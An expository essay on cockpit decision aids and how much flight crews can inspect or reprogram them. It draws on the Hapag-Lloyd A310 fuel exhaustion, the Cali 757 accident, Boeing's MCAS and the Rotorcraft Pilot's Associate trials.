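# Cockpit decision aids that crews can inspect and reprogram

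## What it means to inspect and reprogram a decision aid

A cockpit decision aid is software that helps a flight crew judge a situation or choose what to do, but the crew still makes the decision. Some aids only inform, for example by estimating how much fuel will remain at the destination. Others rank the airports that a damaged aircraft could reach, or recommend one of them. One aid that informs is the flight management system (FMS), which most modern airliners carry. Pilots enter the route, altitude and winds, and the system's outputs include a fuel prediction for any point along the route.

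Cockpit decision aids differ in how much of their workings a crew can see and change. Inspecting an aid means seeing the data, criteria, rules or plan behind its output in time to use that knowledge. Reprogramming it means changing what it will do next by altering its settings, its rules or stored plans, or its code. Both matter most when something breaks and the crew has to consider diverting to another airport.

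### A diversion with the landing gear down

On 12 July 2000 a Hapag-Lloyd Airbus A310 left Chania in Crete for Hanover with 143 passengers, eight crew members and 16.8 tonnes of fuel. Unfalluntersuchungsstelle's *Flugunfall mit dem Motorflugzeug Type Airbus A310 am 12. Juli 2000* (2006), the official Austrian accident report, describes the flight almost minute by minute. After take-off at 09:00 universal time the landing gear would not retract fully. The pilots cycled it four times, then left it down. That was the safe position, but according to FlightGlobal the extra drag made the aircraft burn fuel at about twice the normal cruise rate.

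The crew now had to find out how far the aircraft could fly, which airports lay within that distance and what the weather was like there. They also had to weigh a landing nearby against one that suited the passengers and the airline better. They used the FMS to check the range, and it showed that they could not reach Hanover but could reach Munich with 3.3 tonnes of fuel to spare. When the figure for Munich began to fall, the captain chose Vienna, for which the display showed 2.6 tonnes.

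SKYbrary's *Abnormal Aircraft Configuration and FMS Fuel Predictions* explains why these figures were wrong from the start. The FMS receives no signal from the landing gear, so it takes the current fuel aboard and subtracts what an aircraft with its gear up would burn on the rest of the route. The predicted fuel looks ample far from the destination and falls along the way because the aircraft burns more than the FMS calculated. On this flight, air traffic control kept granting shortcuts that raised the prediction again, and the puzzled pilots talked about phantom fuel.

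The crew had chances to catch the error. At 09:57 the co-pilot noted that half the fuel was gone, 2.9 tonnes more than planned. He began to read out the manual's chapter on flight with the gear down, which forbids the FMS mode that produces fuel predictions, but the captain cut him short because the chapter was only for planning before a flight. At 10:34 the expected fuel at Vienna fell below 1.9 tonnes, the co-pilot's figure for thirty minutes of holding. Under company rules they should then have diverted to the nearest suitable airport. Zagreb was ten minutes away, but they flew on. At 11:12 the co-pilot told the captain that the FMS did not account for drag, and the captain doubted it. Both engines stopped about twelve nautical miles from Vienna, and the aircraft hit the ground about 660 metres short of the runway. Everyone survived, though 26 passengers had minor injuries.

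A better aid could have helped by computing the range with the gear down, marking the airports still within that range, or raising an alarm when the measured fuel burn drifted from the predicted burn.

### FOR-DEC and crew resource management

Airlines also give pilots a mental procedure for such moments. *FOR-DEC* (Hörmann, 1994) presented one that came from a working group of Lufthansa and the German Aerospace Center. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) describes the plain question that goes with each step, such as "What's the matter?" for the facts and "Is everything still ok?" for the check. The hyphen is meant to make pilots stop before they decide and ask what they have missed.

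FOR-DEC is part of crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use all the knowledge in the cockpit. Pilots learn to divide tasks, state their intentions, cross-check each other's figures and speak up when they disagree, whatever their rank.

Both A310 pilots had taken a three-day CRM course, and the captain maintained that they had made every decision together using FOR-DEC. Yet Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 D-AHLB, Wednesday 12 July 2000*, an English summary of the official findings, lists among the causes a failure to develop alternative strategies for the fuel problem. Both statements can be true, because FOR-DEC's six questions do little for a crew that answers the first with a wrong number. It is also unclear how much FOR-DEC helps in general. Soll and colleagues knew of no study that had measured its benefit in daily flying. All 14 pilots who answered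 their questionnaire had used it successfully, but eight thought it counterproductive when time was short or the solution was obvious.

### Four things to inspect

Suppose the pilots had wanted to know whether to believe the figure of 2.6 tonnes for Vienna. They might have started with the input data. A list of inputs would have settled the matter, because it would not have included the position of the landing gear. Faults can also make inputs unreliable. SKYbrary's *A346, en-route, near Amsterdam Netherlands, 2005* describes an Airbus A340-600 on which two engines ran down eleven hours out of Hong Kong, although the aircraft was not short of fuel. The master computer for fuel control had failed, and the crew got no timely warning. That computer managed fuel and gave no advice, but its users also needed to see its condition.

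Crews also need to see the criteria a decision aid uses to judge its answers. During the A310's flight, the airline's operations centre asked the crew to recalculate for Stuttgart, because another A310 was ready there to take the passengers onward. Choosing an airport for that reason is sensible when a flight is disrupted but dangerous when the aircraft is short of fuel. Under the airline's manual, crews were to choose a new destination by remaining range, airport facilities, weather and passenger handling, though safety might limit these considerations after a malfunction. Any aid that ranks airports gives weights to criteria like these, and a crew that cannot see the weights cannot tell whether the top-ranked airport is the safest or the most convenient.

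The reasoning is the path from data and criteria to output. For the fuel figure it is a single subtraction, but for more complicated advice it needs explaining. Montano (2011), in *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Safety-Critical Systems*, tested an aid that offered pilots alternative ways to rearrange an aircraft's onboard computing after a fault. It explained the grounds for each alternative, its consequences and the uncertainty in the sensor data. In seven experiments with thirteen pilots, he found that they made more accurate decisions and, under heavy time pressure, had less workload and frustration. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the sample was small and he was testing his own design.

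Finally, inspecting a decision aid means seeing what it is about to do and what would make it stop. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) want pilots to see the automation's actions both as they happen and a little way ahead. The FMS shows why the stopping conditions matter. SKYbrary notes that in many aircraft types, its fuel predictions disappear after an engine failure but stay on the screen when the landing gear sticks. A pilot used to seeing invalid predictions disappear could reasonably assume that any still displayed are valid.

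Timing decides whether any of this is of use. The ban on the FMS mode stood in the A310's manual for the whole flight.

### Three depths of change

A crew that finds the figure wrong can ignore it, or someone can change what produces it. The gear-down error has a possible remedy at each depth. SKYbrary proposes the remedies in the top and bottom rows, and the middle row is a hypothetical case.

| Depth | Remedy for the gear-down error | Who could make the change | When |
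|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Enter a factor that multiplies the predicted fuel burn | The pilot, if the manufacturer has provided a field for it | In flight |
| Rules or stored plans | Add a rule: when the gear is down, apply the factor from the manual and strike out the ordinary estimate | The airline; in some designs the pilot | Between flights, or in flight where a pilot adapts a stored plan |
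| Code or trained model | Feed the gear position into the FMS and rewrite the fuel calculation | The manufacturer | Between software versions, after new tests |

(A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, where ordinary code gets it from instructions that a programmer wrote. Certification law has its own answer to who may make which change.)

A seemingly trivial change of setting can reverse the advice. The A310's display in effect gave *F* − *B*, where *F* is the fuel aboard and *B* is the normal burn over the rest of the route. A corrected display would give *F* − *kB*, where *k* is the factor applied to the normal burn. For an aircraft with 8 tonnes aboard and a normal burn of 5 tonnes still to come, the uncorrected display shows 3 tonnes left on arrival. With a factor of 1.8, SKYbrary's example for a jammed flap, the aircraft needs 9 tonnes and will run out of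 fuel before it arrives.

How much of the work an aid does is a separate question from what it does. Vogl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation in which that share can change. In adaptable automation, the human changes the software's share. For example, a pilot might have the aid rank airports during a busy descent and show only raw facts in quiet cruise. In adaptive automation, the software changes its own share, as when an eye tracker picks up signs of overload and the ranking appears without a request. An ordinary autopilot is neither in their scheme, because the pilot can switch it on or off but the division of tasks within it stays fixed. Adaptable automation leaves the human in charge, but adjusting it adds a task for a pilot who may already have too many.

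### Reliance, brittleness and trust

Overreliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The A310's crew supplied an example of each on one flight. They judged their reserves by the FMS alone. Then at 11:01 a low-fuel warning came on, correctly, and they continued towards Vienna, 131 nautical miles ahead, with Zagreb 42 miles away. (The second example is not a pure one. Nothing suggests that the pilots disbelieved the warning; they just did not do what it called for.)

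Brittleness is an aid's failure in situations that its designers did not foresee, and the FMS prediction with the gear down is close to a textbook case. Airbus objected to that reading, telling investigators, according to FlightGlobal, that the FMS had worked as designed because it was never designed to predict fuel with the gear down. This is a fair defence of the computer, but it also describes the pilots' problem rather well, since the prediction stayed in its usual place on the screen after it was no longer valid.

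According to SKYbrary, such a display predicts reliably when its data are correct and the aircraft is in a normal configuration, but not when the configuration is abnormal. A pilot's trust in it should vary accordingly. The captain kept trusting the display even when his co-pilot told him about the drag, answering that the fuel calculation had been right as far as Zagreb.

More trust is a poor design goal in itself. Imagine an aid that is right in 95 situations out of 100. Pilots who always follow it will be wrong five times, while those who rely on their own judgement may well be wrong more often. If so, persuading the second group to trust the aid would reduce their errors, but not below five. To avoid those five, pilots need some cue that distinguishes the situations where the aid is wrong. So a finding that pilots trust a new aid more doesn't show that their decisions have improved unless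 we also know whether they followed it more often when it was right or when it was wrong.

### The case for aids that crews can change

The argument starts from the claim that designers cannot foresee every situation. Hapag-Lloyd conceded as much about its own procedures when it wrote in its operations manual that "it is not practicable to cover every aspect and all possible circumstances" of a flight. The accident supports a somewhat weaker claim, that designers can leave out even a familiar situation. A gear that fails to retract is a familiar fault. The captain had practised it in training five times, most recently three months earlier, and the manufacturer's checklist had a step for working out the fuel burn. But the aid had no provision for it, and the training records show no exercise in FMS fuel calculation under such conditions. This may be enough for the argument, because an omission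 does the same harm whether or not somebody could have foreseen it.

The claim that crews hold knowledge the aid lacks is true of this flight, since both pilots knew the gear was down and the calculation did not include that fact. But the co-pilot understood the limits of the FMS and the captain disputed them, so they might have left a field for a correction factor empty while they argued. Crews have to agree on such knowledge before they can enter it into the software, and reaching that agreement is a matter for CRM.

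The last premise is that a crew able to correct an aid need not discard it. SKYbrary advises crews in an abnormal configuration to disregard the FMS fuel predictions and work out range from fuel flow and the manufacturer's penalty figures. This advice is sound, but it gives pilots extra arithmetic when they are already dealing with a problem. If they could enter a fuel penalty factor, they could keep the computer's route and wind calculations and correct only the fuel consumption. They would still need the right factor, and the airline's cruise tables for flight with the gear down stopped at about 25,000 feet, while the A310 was cruising at about 31,000.

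There is also an unstated premise that the crew will notice in time that the aid needs correcting, and this is the premise that failed over the Balkans. A crew that could fully reprogram the FMS but couldn't see its inputs would probably have flown the same route to the same field, so the ability to inspect seems to me more basic than the ability to reprogram.

### The case against

Changing a decision aid takes time, which crews lack in an emergency. The A310's co-pilot spent nearly an hour trying to reach the company by radio because the company's own long-range station was out of service. Eight of 14 experienced pilots found a six-step mnemonic a hindrance when time was short, and they are unlikely to find an editing screen more helpful.

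Changes can also be wrong. A pilot in a hurry who types 1.08 for 1.8 in the example above gets a forecast of 2.6 tonnes on arrival, and the display looks the same as it would for a correct forecast. A crew set on Vienna could also adjust an aid until it favoured Vienna. One A320 captain and instructor told Soll and colleagues that pilots use FOR-DEC "rather as a justification of a decision".

A manufacturer tests particular versions of its software, so each local change produces behaviour that nobody has tested. Local versions also diverge. The manufacturer's checklist for the A310's gear fault told pilots to determine the fuel burn, but the airline's own checklist had no such step. Whether the airline dropped the step or never adopted it, its pilots flew with the poorer version. On this view, the proper remedy is what SKYbrary calls the ultimate solution, in which the manufacturer makes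 the aircraft's configuration an input to the FMS once, for every crew, so nobody has to type anything in flight.

Supporters of crew-changeable aids can answer that a good design allows crews only a few bounded changes, displays each one and makes it easy to reverse. Such a design addresses much of the objection about error and some of the objection about testing. But designers have to choose the bounds beforehand, and to choose them well they must guess which corrections crews will need. The manufacturer's remedy has the same limitation, since it covers only the configurations the manufacturer thought to include.

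## The flight management computer that crews already program

The flight management system that misled the A310's crew about fuel can also steer an aircraft. Pilots have decades of experience reprogramming it in flight, which they do whenever a controller changes their clearance, sometimes several times in one descent. Much of that experience has been good. The best-known case of a change that went wrong is the 1995 accident near Cali.

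### From the database to the autopilot

A flight management system (FMS) works out where the aircraft is from radio beacons, satellite signals and inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own motion. To find the direction or distance to anywhere else, it needs a stored navigation database. According to *Airborne Navigation Databases*, a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook chapter, this database contains fixed points such as beacons, airports and waypoints (named positions on a route), and links them into airways, departures, arrivals and approaches.

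Each such procedure is a chain of legs, each with a path to follow and a condition that ends it. In the first leg of a departure from Grand Junction, Colorado, the aircraft holds the runway heading until 6,000 feet. In the second, it turns right and flies direct to a beacon. The industry's data format, ARINC 424, has 23 types of leg, and no equipment on the market can use all of them. When the equipment does not support a type, the people who prepare the data pick the nearest approximation, and the FAA warns that the aircraft may then fly the procedure incorrectly.

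Crews build their route from these stored parts. Each pilot has a control display unit (CDU), a keyboard with a small screen. The pilot can use it to select a stored approach, add or delete a waypoint, or command the aircraft to fly "direct to" a point. The change remains a draft until somebody presses the execute button.

Whether the aircraft then follows the route depends on the autopilot's mode. The autopilot follows the FMS route in lateral navigation mode, but in heading mode it flies the compass heading that a pilot has dialled in and ignores the route shown on the map. Separate vertical modes control climb and descent.

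Pilots can check their work in several places. The CDU lists the waypoints as text, a strip on the main flight display shows the active modes, and a map shows the aircraft's position and the route ahead. On the Boeing 757's map, the active route is a solid magenta line and a draft change is a dashed white one.

### Who can change which part

| Part | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
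| Route | Fly direct to a beacon | Either pilot, in flight |
| Mode | Follow a dialled heading, ignoring the route | Either pilot, in flight |
| Navigation database | Give a beacon a new position or identifier | The data supplier, in the next edition |
| Program | Keep waypoints on the screen that "direct to" used to delete | The manufacturer, in a new version that the airline installs |

The database is updated on a fixed schedule. The FAA publishes the official American data set, *Coded Instrument Flight Procedures*, every 28 days. One edition, for example, covers 1 to 29 October 2026. The data need further processing before an FMS can use them.

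Airlines long needed a mechanic to load each edition of the database. On older large jets, the computer sat in an electronics bay, and the mechanic connected a portable loader to it. If the database expired while the aircraft was away from base, the airline could fly with restrictions, reroute the aircraft to a repair station or send a mechanic out. The Federal Register's *Pilot Loading of Aeronautical Database Updates* (2012) sets out an FAA rule that has let airline pilots load updates since January 2013, if the task requires no tools or special access. Loading an edition does not let pilots change its contents. American crews also may not replace a missing approach by typing in its waypoints, because they must retrieve the whole procedure by name.

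A crew programs the route from parts that other people have defined and named. The pilots at Cali did not know what the supplier had named one of those parts.

### Seven minutes near Cali

American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757, left Miami for Cali, Colombia, almost two hours late on 20 December 1995. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official investigation by Colombia's aviation authority, reconstructs the plane's descent that night. Cali's airport lies in a narrow valley between mountains of up to 14,000 feet, and its controllers had no radar. The first officer, who was flying, had never been to Cali. The captain, who had landed there 13 times, handled the radio.

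At 21:34:59 the controller cleared the flight to the Cali beacon and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon north of the airport and the starting point of the approach. The captain read this back as a clearance "direct" to Cali and the controller confirmed it. The captain then gave the FMS a "direct to" command, which also deleted every waypoint between the aircraft and Cali, including Tulua.

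About ninety seconds after the clearance, the controller offered runway 19, which the aircraft could reach straight from the north. The crew had expected runway 01 and had its approach in the computer. They accepted within four seconds, and the first officer said, "we'll have to scramble to get down". The crew now had to find and study another chart, set up another approach and descend faster.

The new clearance included the Rozo 1 arrival, which starts at Tulua and ends at Rozo, a beacon 2.6 miles from the runway. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1996) to the FAA, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out that arrivals are usually named after their first point. The crew may therefore have looked for Rozo at the start of the arrival. The captain asked whether he could fly direct to Rozo "and then do the Rozo arrival". The controller agreed, but later told investigators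 that the question had made little sense.

On the chart, Rozo's identifier was the letter R. One of the pilots (the investigators could not tell which) entered R in the FMS. It listed twelve beacons with that identifier, nearest first, and the pilot chose the first, Romeo, in Bogotá, some 132 miles to the east-northeast. Rozo was not in the list. Colombia had given both beacons the same letter and the same frequency, but the database could not hold two beacons with one identifier in the same country. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied both the database and the chart, had assigned R to the beacon in the larger city and stored the other under its full name, ROZO.

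The aircraft passed Tulua at 21:37:43 and began turning left out of the valley, still descending. About a minute later the first officer asked, "Uh, where are we?" By the NTSB's timing, the left turn lasted 98 seconds and ended on a heading of 101 degrees, close to due east. The crew then turned right, back towards the runway's extended centreline, but a mountain ridge was now in the way. The ground proximity warning sounded twelve seconds before the end of the recording. The first officer pulled up under full power, but the aircraft struck trees near the summit at about 8,900 feet. Four of the 163 people on board survived.

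### What the crew could and could not see

The 757 did preview a course change before the crew executed it. When investigators entered R in a Boeing simulator, a dashed white line ran off the map towards the east-northeast. When they pressed execute, the line turned magenta and the simulated aircraft turned to follow it. The flight was heading south to a runway straight ahead, so a glance at the dashed line would have been enough to raise a doubt. The CDU also showed the beacon's latitude and longitude, but the NTSB thought comparing coordinates was slow and difficult for a busy crew and considered the map the better check.

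American also required a pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course. Aeronautica Civil found that the crew had done neither, mainly because they had put themselves under time pressure. American's investigators found that the mistake had gone unnoticed for 66 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Blames Code in Computer for Colombia Crash*.

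The pilots could not have learned some of the other important facts from their screens. The map showed no terrain. It also left out beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them, so the captain kept searching the computer for Tulua after he had flown past it. Nobody had told the pilots that R meant one beacon on the chart and another in the FMS. They had few cues that the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that steepen a descent, were still out during the final climb. According to the NTSB's initial study, retracting them one second into the manoeuvre could have taken the aircraft 150 feet above the point where it hit.

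Aeronautica Civil found that the probable causes were the crew's poor planning of the approach, their failure to abandon it, and their continued use of the FMS when it confused them. It listed the deleted waypoints and the mismatched names as contributing factors. This ranking is defensible because most crews flew the same equipment safely, but it is less helpful to designers, who cannot choose the crew.

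The computer executed both commands correctly, but the captain apparently missed that "direct to Cali" would make waypoints disappear, and neither pilot intended to fly to the beacon that "direct to R" selected. A better preview of the first command would have named the waypoints about to disappear. For the second, it could have stated in words that the beacon was 132 miles away and required a left turn, which is hard to confuse with a beacon beside the runway ahead.

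A preview only helps if someone looks at it, so the second pilot's check matters. At Cali the airline's rules required that check, but either pilot could execute a change without the other's confirmation. A system could hold a large course change until the second pilot confirms it. This would add a few seconds to each such change, and a hurried pilot might well confirm out of habit. The Cali pilots had agreed on a different runway in four seconds. The NTSB made 17 recommendations, none of them for such a lock. It asked for an FMS that keeps intermediate waypoints on display, matching names on the charts and in the computer, and a trial of warning equipment with a terrain map. Boeing had already written software that kept the waypoints on display, but it was an optional retrofit that this aircraft did not have.

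Training alone looks like a weak remedy. In 1992 a Thai Airways A310 hit a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were using the FMS to find out where they were. American had discussed that accident in courses that more than 95 per cent of its pilots attended, and had advised them to disengage the FMS when it made a situation more confusing. The Cali pilots had probably taken the course. Aeronautica Civil concluded that it was not enough to warn crews about relying too much on automation and tell them to turn it off.

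### Mode confusion and five faults in the interface

Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is mistaken about which mode the automation is in, and therefore about what it will do next. Suppose one knob sets the descent angle in one mode and the descent rate in another. A pilot who dials 33, meaning 3.3 degrees, expects to lose about 800 feet a minute at 140 knots. In the other mode, dialing 33 commands a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Aeronautica Civil cited research by Sarter and Woods on pilots who lost track of the active mode, and by Wiener, who had often heard even experienced crews ask, "What's it doing now?" At Cali, the pilots' main error concerned the destination, so the accident was not a pure case of mode confusion, but they too expected something different from what the automation had been instructed to do.

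Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001), in *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit*, looked for the causes in the design of the interface. The three worked at Honeywell, the University of Colorado and NASA. They divided the use of an FMS into five steps, and found a common design error at each:

- The pilot has to translate the controller's instruction into terms the computer accepts, because it offers no direct function for the task.
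- The pilot has to remember which page to open, because no label or menu leads there.
- Nothing on the screen indicates the format in which to type the entry.
- Nothing indicates where to insert it.
- The display does not show plainly what the automation will now do, so the pilot has to work it out.

A controller might, for example, ask a crew to fly parallel to their route and 20 miles to the right of it. On a Boeing 777, the pilot has to open the route page and type R20. The screen does not prompt for this format, and no other task uses it. Observers had seen airline pilots try different formats until the computer accepted one.

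Sherry and colleagues drew on an analysis of 102 tasks on the 777. In 74 per cent of them, pilots needed to remember a sequence of actions. They had to remember how to reach the page in 35 per cent and how to format the entry in 29 per cent. Even among tasks that come up less than once in 20 flights, 46 per cent depended on such recall, and earlier research suggested that people complete rarely used steps of this kind less than half the time. The percentages measure how much pilots have to remember to use the interface, not how often they make mistakes with it.

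Sherry and colleagues listed "direct to" among the tasks that the FMS supported directly, and a change of arrival runway among those it did not. This fits Cali well, though the match may not be exact because the aircraft there was an older type. Its crew had little time to program a runway change, and both of the changes that caused trouble were "direct to" commands.

The paper recommended menus and lists in place of typing. That would prevent many errors, but the pilot at Cali did choose from a list, and the right item was missing from it. A list needs to show enough about each item for the user to recognize when none is right. As an example of good feedback, the paper gave a green arc on the map that marks where a descending aircraft will reach its selected altitude. The arc moves when the pilot changes the descent.

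Regulators have been slow to turn such findings into requirements. In the NASA report *Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface*, Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues (2019) set out 40 questions to ask about a cockpit interface, including how modes change, whether data are valid, and whether pilots can see what the automation is doing and intervene. They welcomed a newer FAA rule on the crew's use of installed systems, but found that regulations still did not address some of the 40 questions.

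### MCAS, which crews could neither program nor see

Unlike the turn at Cali, which the pilots commanded, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX acted without any command from the crew. Boeing added it to push the nose down in manual flight when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, which it did by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

*Boeing's new cockpit design*, an article by the aviation consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, lists what was hidden from pilots about MCAS. The system took the angle of attack from a single sensor. Neither the crew manual nor the training for pilots moving from earlier 737s described it. It had no display of its own, and pilots got no alert when it became active. False readings from the sensor activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.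 Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Crews could still interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again a few seconds after the pilot let go. They could stop it with two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, but then they had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. Using these switches was part of an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. To know to use that checklist, a crew had to recognise the problem as a runaway, even though the stabiliser moved in bursts and the faulty sensor was also shaking the control column and setting off speed and altitude warnings. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but they were flying too fast to turn the wheel by hand.

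The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with revised software. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can overpower it with the control column. Manuals and simulator training now cover it. The changes made MCAS safer and better known to pilots, but the manufacturer still decides how it behaves.

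Boeing's wider plans are called explainable automation. The JDA article, written after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, reprints an account by John Persinos, who writes that Boeing's engineers want pilots to be able to trace, understand and easily override every automated action. The system would explain its alerts and combine data from several sensors into one picture of the aircraft's condition. This is second-hand evidence of Boeing's intentions, and the article reports no trial in which pilots understood the new displays better than the old ones.

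JDA also warns that a display that merges data from independent instruments, such as airspeed, pitch and thrust, may prevent pilots from comparing them, which is how they catch a bad sensor. JDA therefore wants the merged display to show which data it combines, how it produced the result, how certain the result is and what to do if it is wrong. A crew in an emergency would have little time to read all that, so Boeing's choice of what to show first is important.

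## The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate and its guesses about crew intent

In 1986 the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began building the Pilot's Associate, software meant to work out for itself what a fighter pilot was trying to do, and help. In *Pilot's Associate*, Banks and Lizza (1991) describe five cooperating programs. Two assessed the outside world and the aircraft's own systems, two planned tactics and the mission, and one handled communication with the pilot. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a history of DARPA projects, the programs sometimes gave conflicting advice because each had its own objective. Lockheed's team responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer what the pilot wanted and fit its advice to it. But the software could not reliably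 recognise certain manoeuvres, and it never reached service.

Designers of its successors had reasons to pay more attention to the interface. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Miller and Dorneich (2006) looked back on 25 years of such projects, most of which Miller had worked on. They estimated that interface design typically took 5 per cent or less of the effort, even though faults in any other part reached the pilot through the interface. They also recalled that pilots often refused to use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override it.

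The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate (RPA), a project of about $80 million that ended in 1999, was for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters. Miller and Victor Riley explained why crew intent is harder to infer in helicopters in a paper in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995). A helicopter can slow down, stop and hover, so its crew can do their tasks in many different orders. Miller and Riley therefore wanted crews to be able to declare their goals directly to the associate, but never to be required to.

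Crew intent is easier to infer on ordinary flights in light aircraft. In *Decision Support for the General Aviation Pilot*, Painter, Trang and colleagues (1997) inferred the phase of flight from measurements such as altitude, airspeed and rate of climb, which differ enough between take-off, cruise and landing to tell them apart. By contrast, a helicopter hovering behind a ridge could be hiding, searching or about to fire.

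### From the crew's actions to a new display

The RPA's Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) managed the pilots' screens. In *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999), Miller and Boeing's Matthew Hannen explain the CIM through a two-minute scenario in which a crew on reconnaissance meets an unexpected enemy.

The CIM relied on a task network, a model of every task the crew could perform in the aircraft and the alternative ways of doing each. Before take-off, the network was matched to the mission plan. Each task had conditions that started and ended it. For example, if the sensors detected an enemy, the task "actions on contact" became active, which meant evading, scanning and reporting the threat.

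Sensors of the time could not detect small-arms fire, so the CIM also had a crew intent estimator, which compared the pilots' behaviour with stored templates. Evasive turns, a swinging weapon and radio calls might together match the template for actions on contact. The estimator would then mark that task as active even though no sensor had reported an enemy.

Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the CIM worked out a new arrangement of the cockpit:

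1. It divided the tasks among the pilot, the copilot and the machine, using only combinations that the pilots had approved. The copilot might report the enemy alone, for instance, or the software might prepare the report for the copilot to approve, or send it without approval.
2. It chose pages for the three screens in front of each crew member. On contact with an enemy, these would usually be a sensor page, a tactical map and a flight page. Once the crew decided to attack, a weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page.
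3. It chose the symbols on each page. Routes and passage points gave way to the enemy's position and the reach of his weapons.
4. It placed pop-up windows where they covered the least important information. One such window gave nine scores to explain a recommended combat position, and in the wrong place it could hide the enemy on the map.
5. It panned and zoomed the map, from a wide view for navigation to a detailed one around the threat.

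The CIM then scored the arrangement, penalizing estimated workload, unmet information needs, departures from what the pilots expected and instability in the display. If there was time, it searched for a better-scoring arrangement before changing the screens. Most task changes made no visible difference to the screens.

A wrong inference could be a nuisance or a danger. For example, a crew that meant to fly on past a threat might lose the route symbols it was using because its manoeuvres resembled a response to an attack.

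### The four buttons and what lay behind them

Each pilot had four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of the main instrument panel. They displayed, in words, the inferred mission context and the top-priority task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot could press them to override an inferred task and enter another. Miller and Dorneich compare this to telling a human copilot that you do not intend to attack, so "please quit trying to help me do so". Earlier associates had offered no such direct way to see and correct the inference.

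Before a mission, a designer recorded the pilots' preferences for task allocation, symbols, displays and window positions. The pilots could also use a page called TAILOR to switch off any or all of the CIM's behaviours, before or during a flight.

| Part of the CIM | What the crew could see | What the crew could change |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred tasks | The mission context and three top-priority tasks | The current task, in flight |
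| Division of tasks | The associate's top-priority task | Approved and preferred combinations, before the mission |
| Pages, symbols, windows and map | The result on the screens | Preferences before the mission; corrections and on-off settings in flight |
| Templates and scoring | No display that Miller describes | No control that Miller describes |

All of these changes were to settings. The buttons showed which task the estimator had inferred, but Miller mentions no display of the actions that led to the inference, how certain it was, or which other tasks had come close. He also describes no way to see why one screen arrangement had scored better than another.

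This may have been enough for a quick correction. A pilot who reads "attack" while not attacking knows the label is wrong, and an explanation of the template would only take time to read. But a pilot who wants to predict the next mistake needs to know what the estimator reacts to. Correcting the label probably didn't prevent the same mistake from happening again. Miller and Dorneich say that few associate projects had the money to build in learning, and Miller describes no way for a correction to change a template.

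### Eight pilots in a simulator

In February and March 1998, four two-pilot crews tested the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona. The pilots had first received an average of 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours of classroom training each. The simulated missions included active enemies and changes of orders, and people played the roles of the operations centre, the artillery and up to three accompanying aircraft.

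Every crew flew with two versions of the cockpit. One had advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment. The other had the same equipment plus the associate, including the CIM. With each version, each crew flew seven shorter scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes and two full missions of an hour to an hour and a half. The order varied between crews to limit the effect of practice.

This comparison was fair in one important respect, because any advantage the associate showed could not have come from better sensors. But it tested the whole associate, including its planners and data fusion, so it could not isolate the CIM's contribution. The CIM was also incomplete. Its intent estimator worked only for actions on contact, and the simulation left out the division of tasks between crew and machine because budget and time were limited.

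After the last full mission with each version, the pilots filled in a questionnaire with five-point scales. The team had decided beforehand that an average of 3.5 would count as satisfactory. Three of the four display behaviours (choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing windows and adjusting the map) reached that average. The pilots generally rated them between "of use" and "of considerable use".

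The pilots said they overrode or corrected these behaviours somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then". They reported doing so least often for the choice of symbols, which averaged 4.5, halfway between "seldom" and "never". These figures are the pilots' impressions, and Miller gives no count of actual corrections.

Pilots reported that the intent estimator frequently recognised actions on contact when it should have, with an average rating of 4.15. They rated the frequency of false alarms when they meant to continue past a threat at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". The designers planned to make the estimator better at distinguishing a deliberate attack from a response to an unexpected threat. Pilots rated the usefulness of the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4, where 4 meant "of considerable use", though some complained of too little training with them.

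The two versions differed most clearly in workload. On the Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, the average was 57 points without the associate and 46 with it. This difference was statistically significant, and so were the differences in mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort. Frustration fell by less, and the change was just short of significant. Pilots also rated themselves over half a point more effective on four kinds of mission task, but the questionnaire's item on performance showed no significant difference.

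The workload analysis appears to have treated the eight pilots as independent, but they flew as four crews, and a bad mission for one pilot was probably bad for their crewmate too. The pilots also knew which version they were flying, and the people reporting the results had helped build the system.

None of this shows that the crews fought or flew better. Miller was still analysing the objective performance data and left them for a later paper. In 2006, Miller and Dorneich wrote that associate systems had improved human performance, citing 1999 work by Miller and Hannen, but they gave no figures.

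### Did the buttons make the mistakes tolerable?

Miller noticed that the pilots accepted the CIM even though it made mistakes. He suggested that its predictability and the task buttons "may have contributed" to their acceptance. The experiment did not test the buttons' effect separately, because crews had either the whole associate, including the buttons, or no associate at all.

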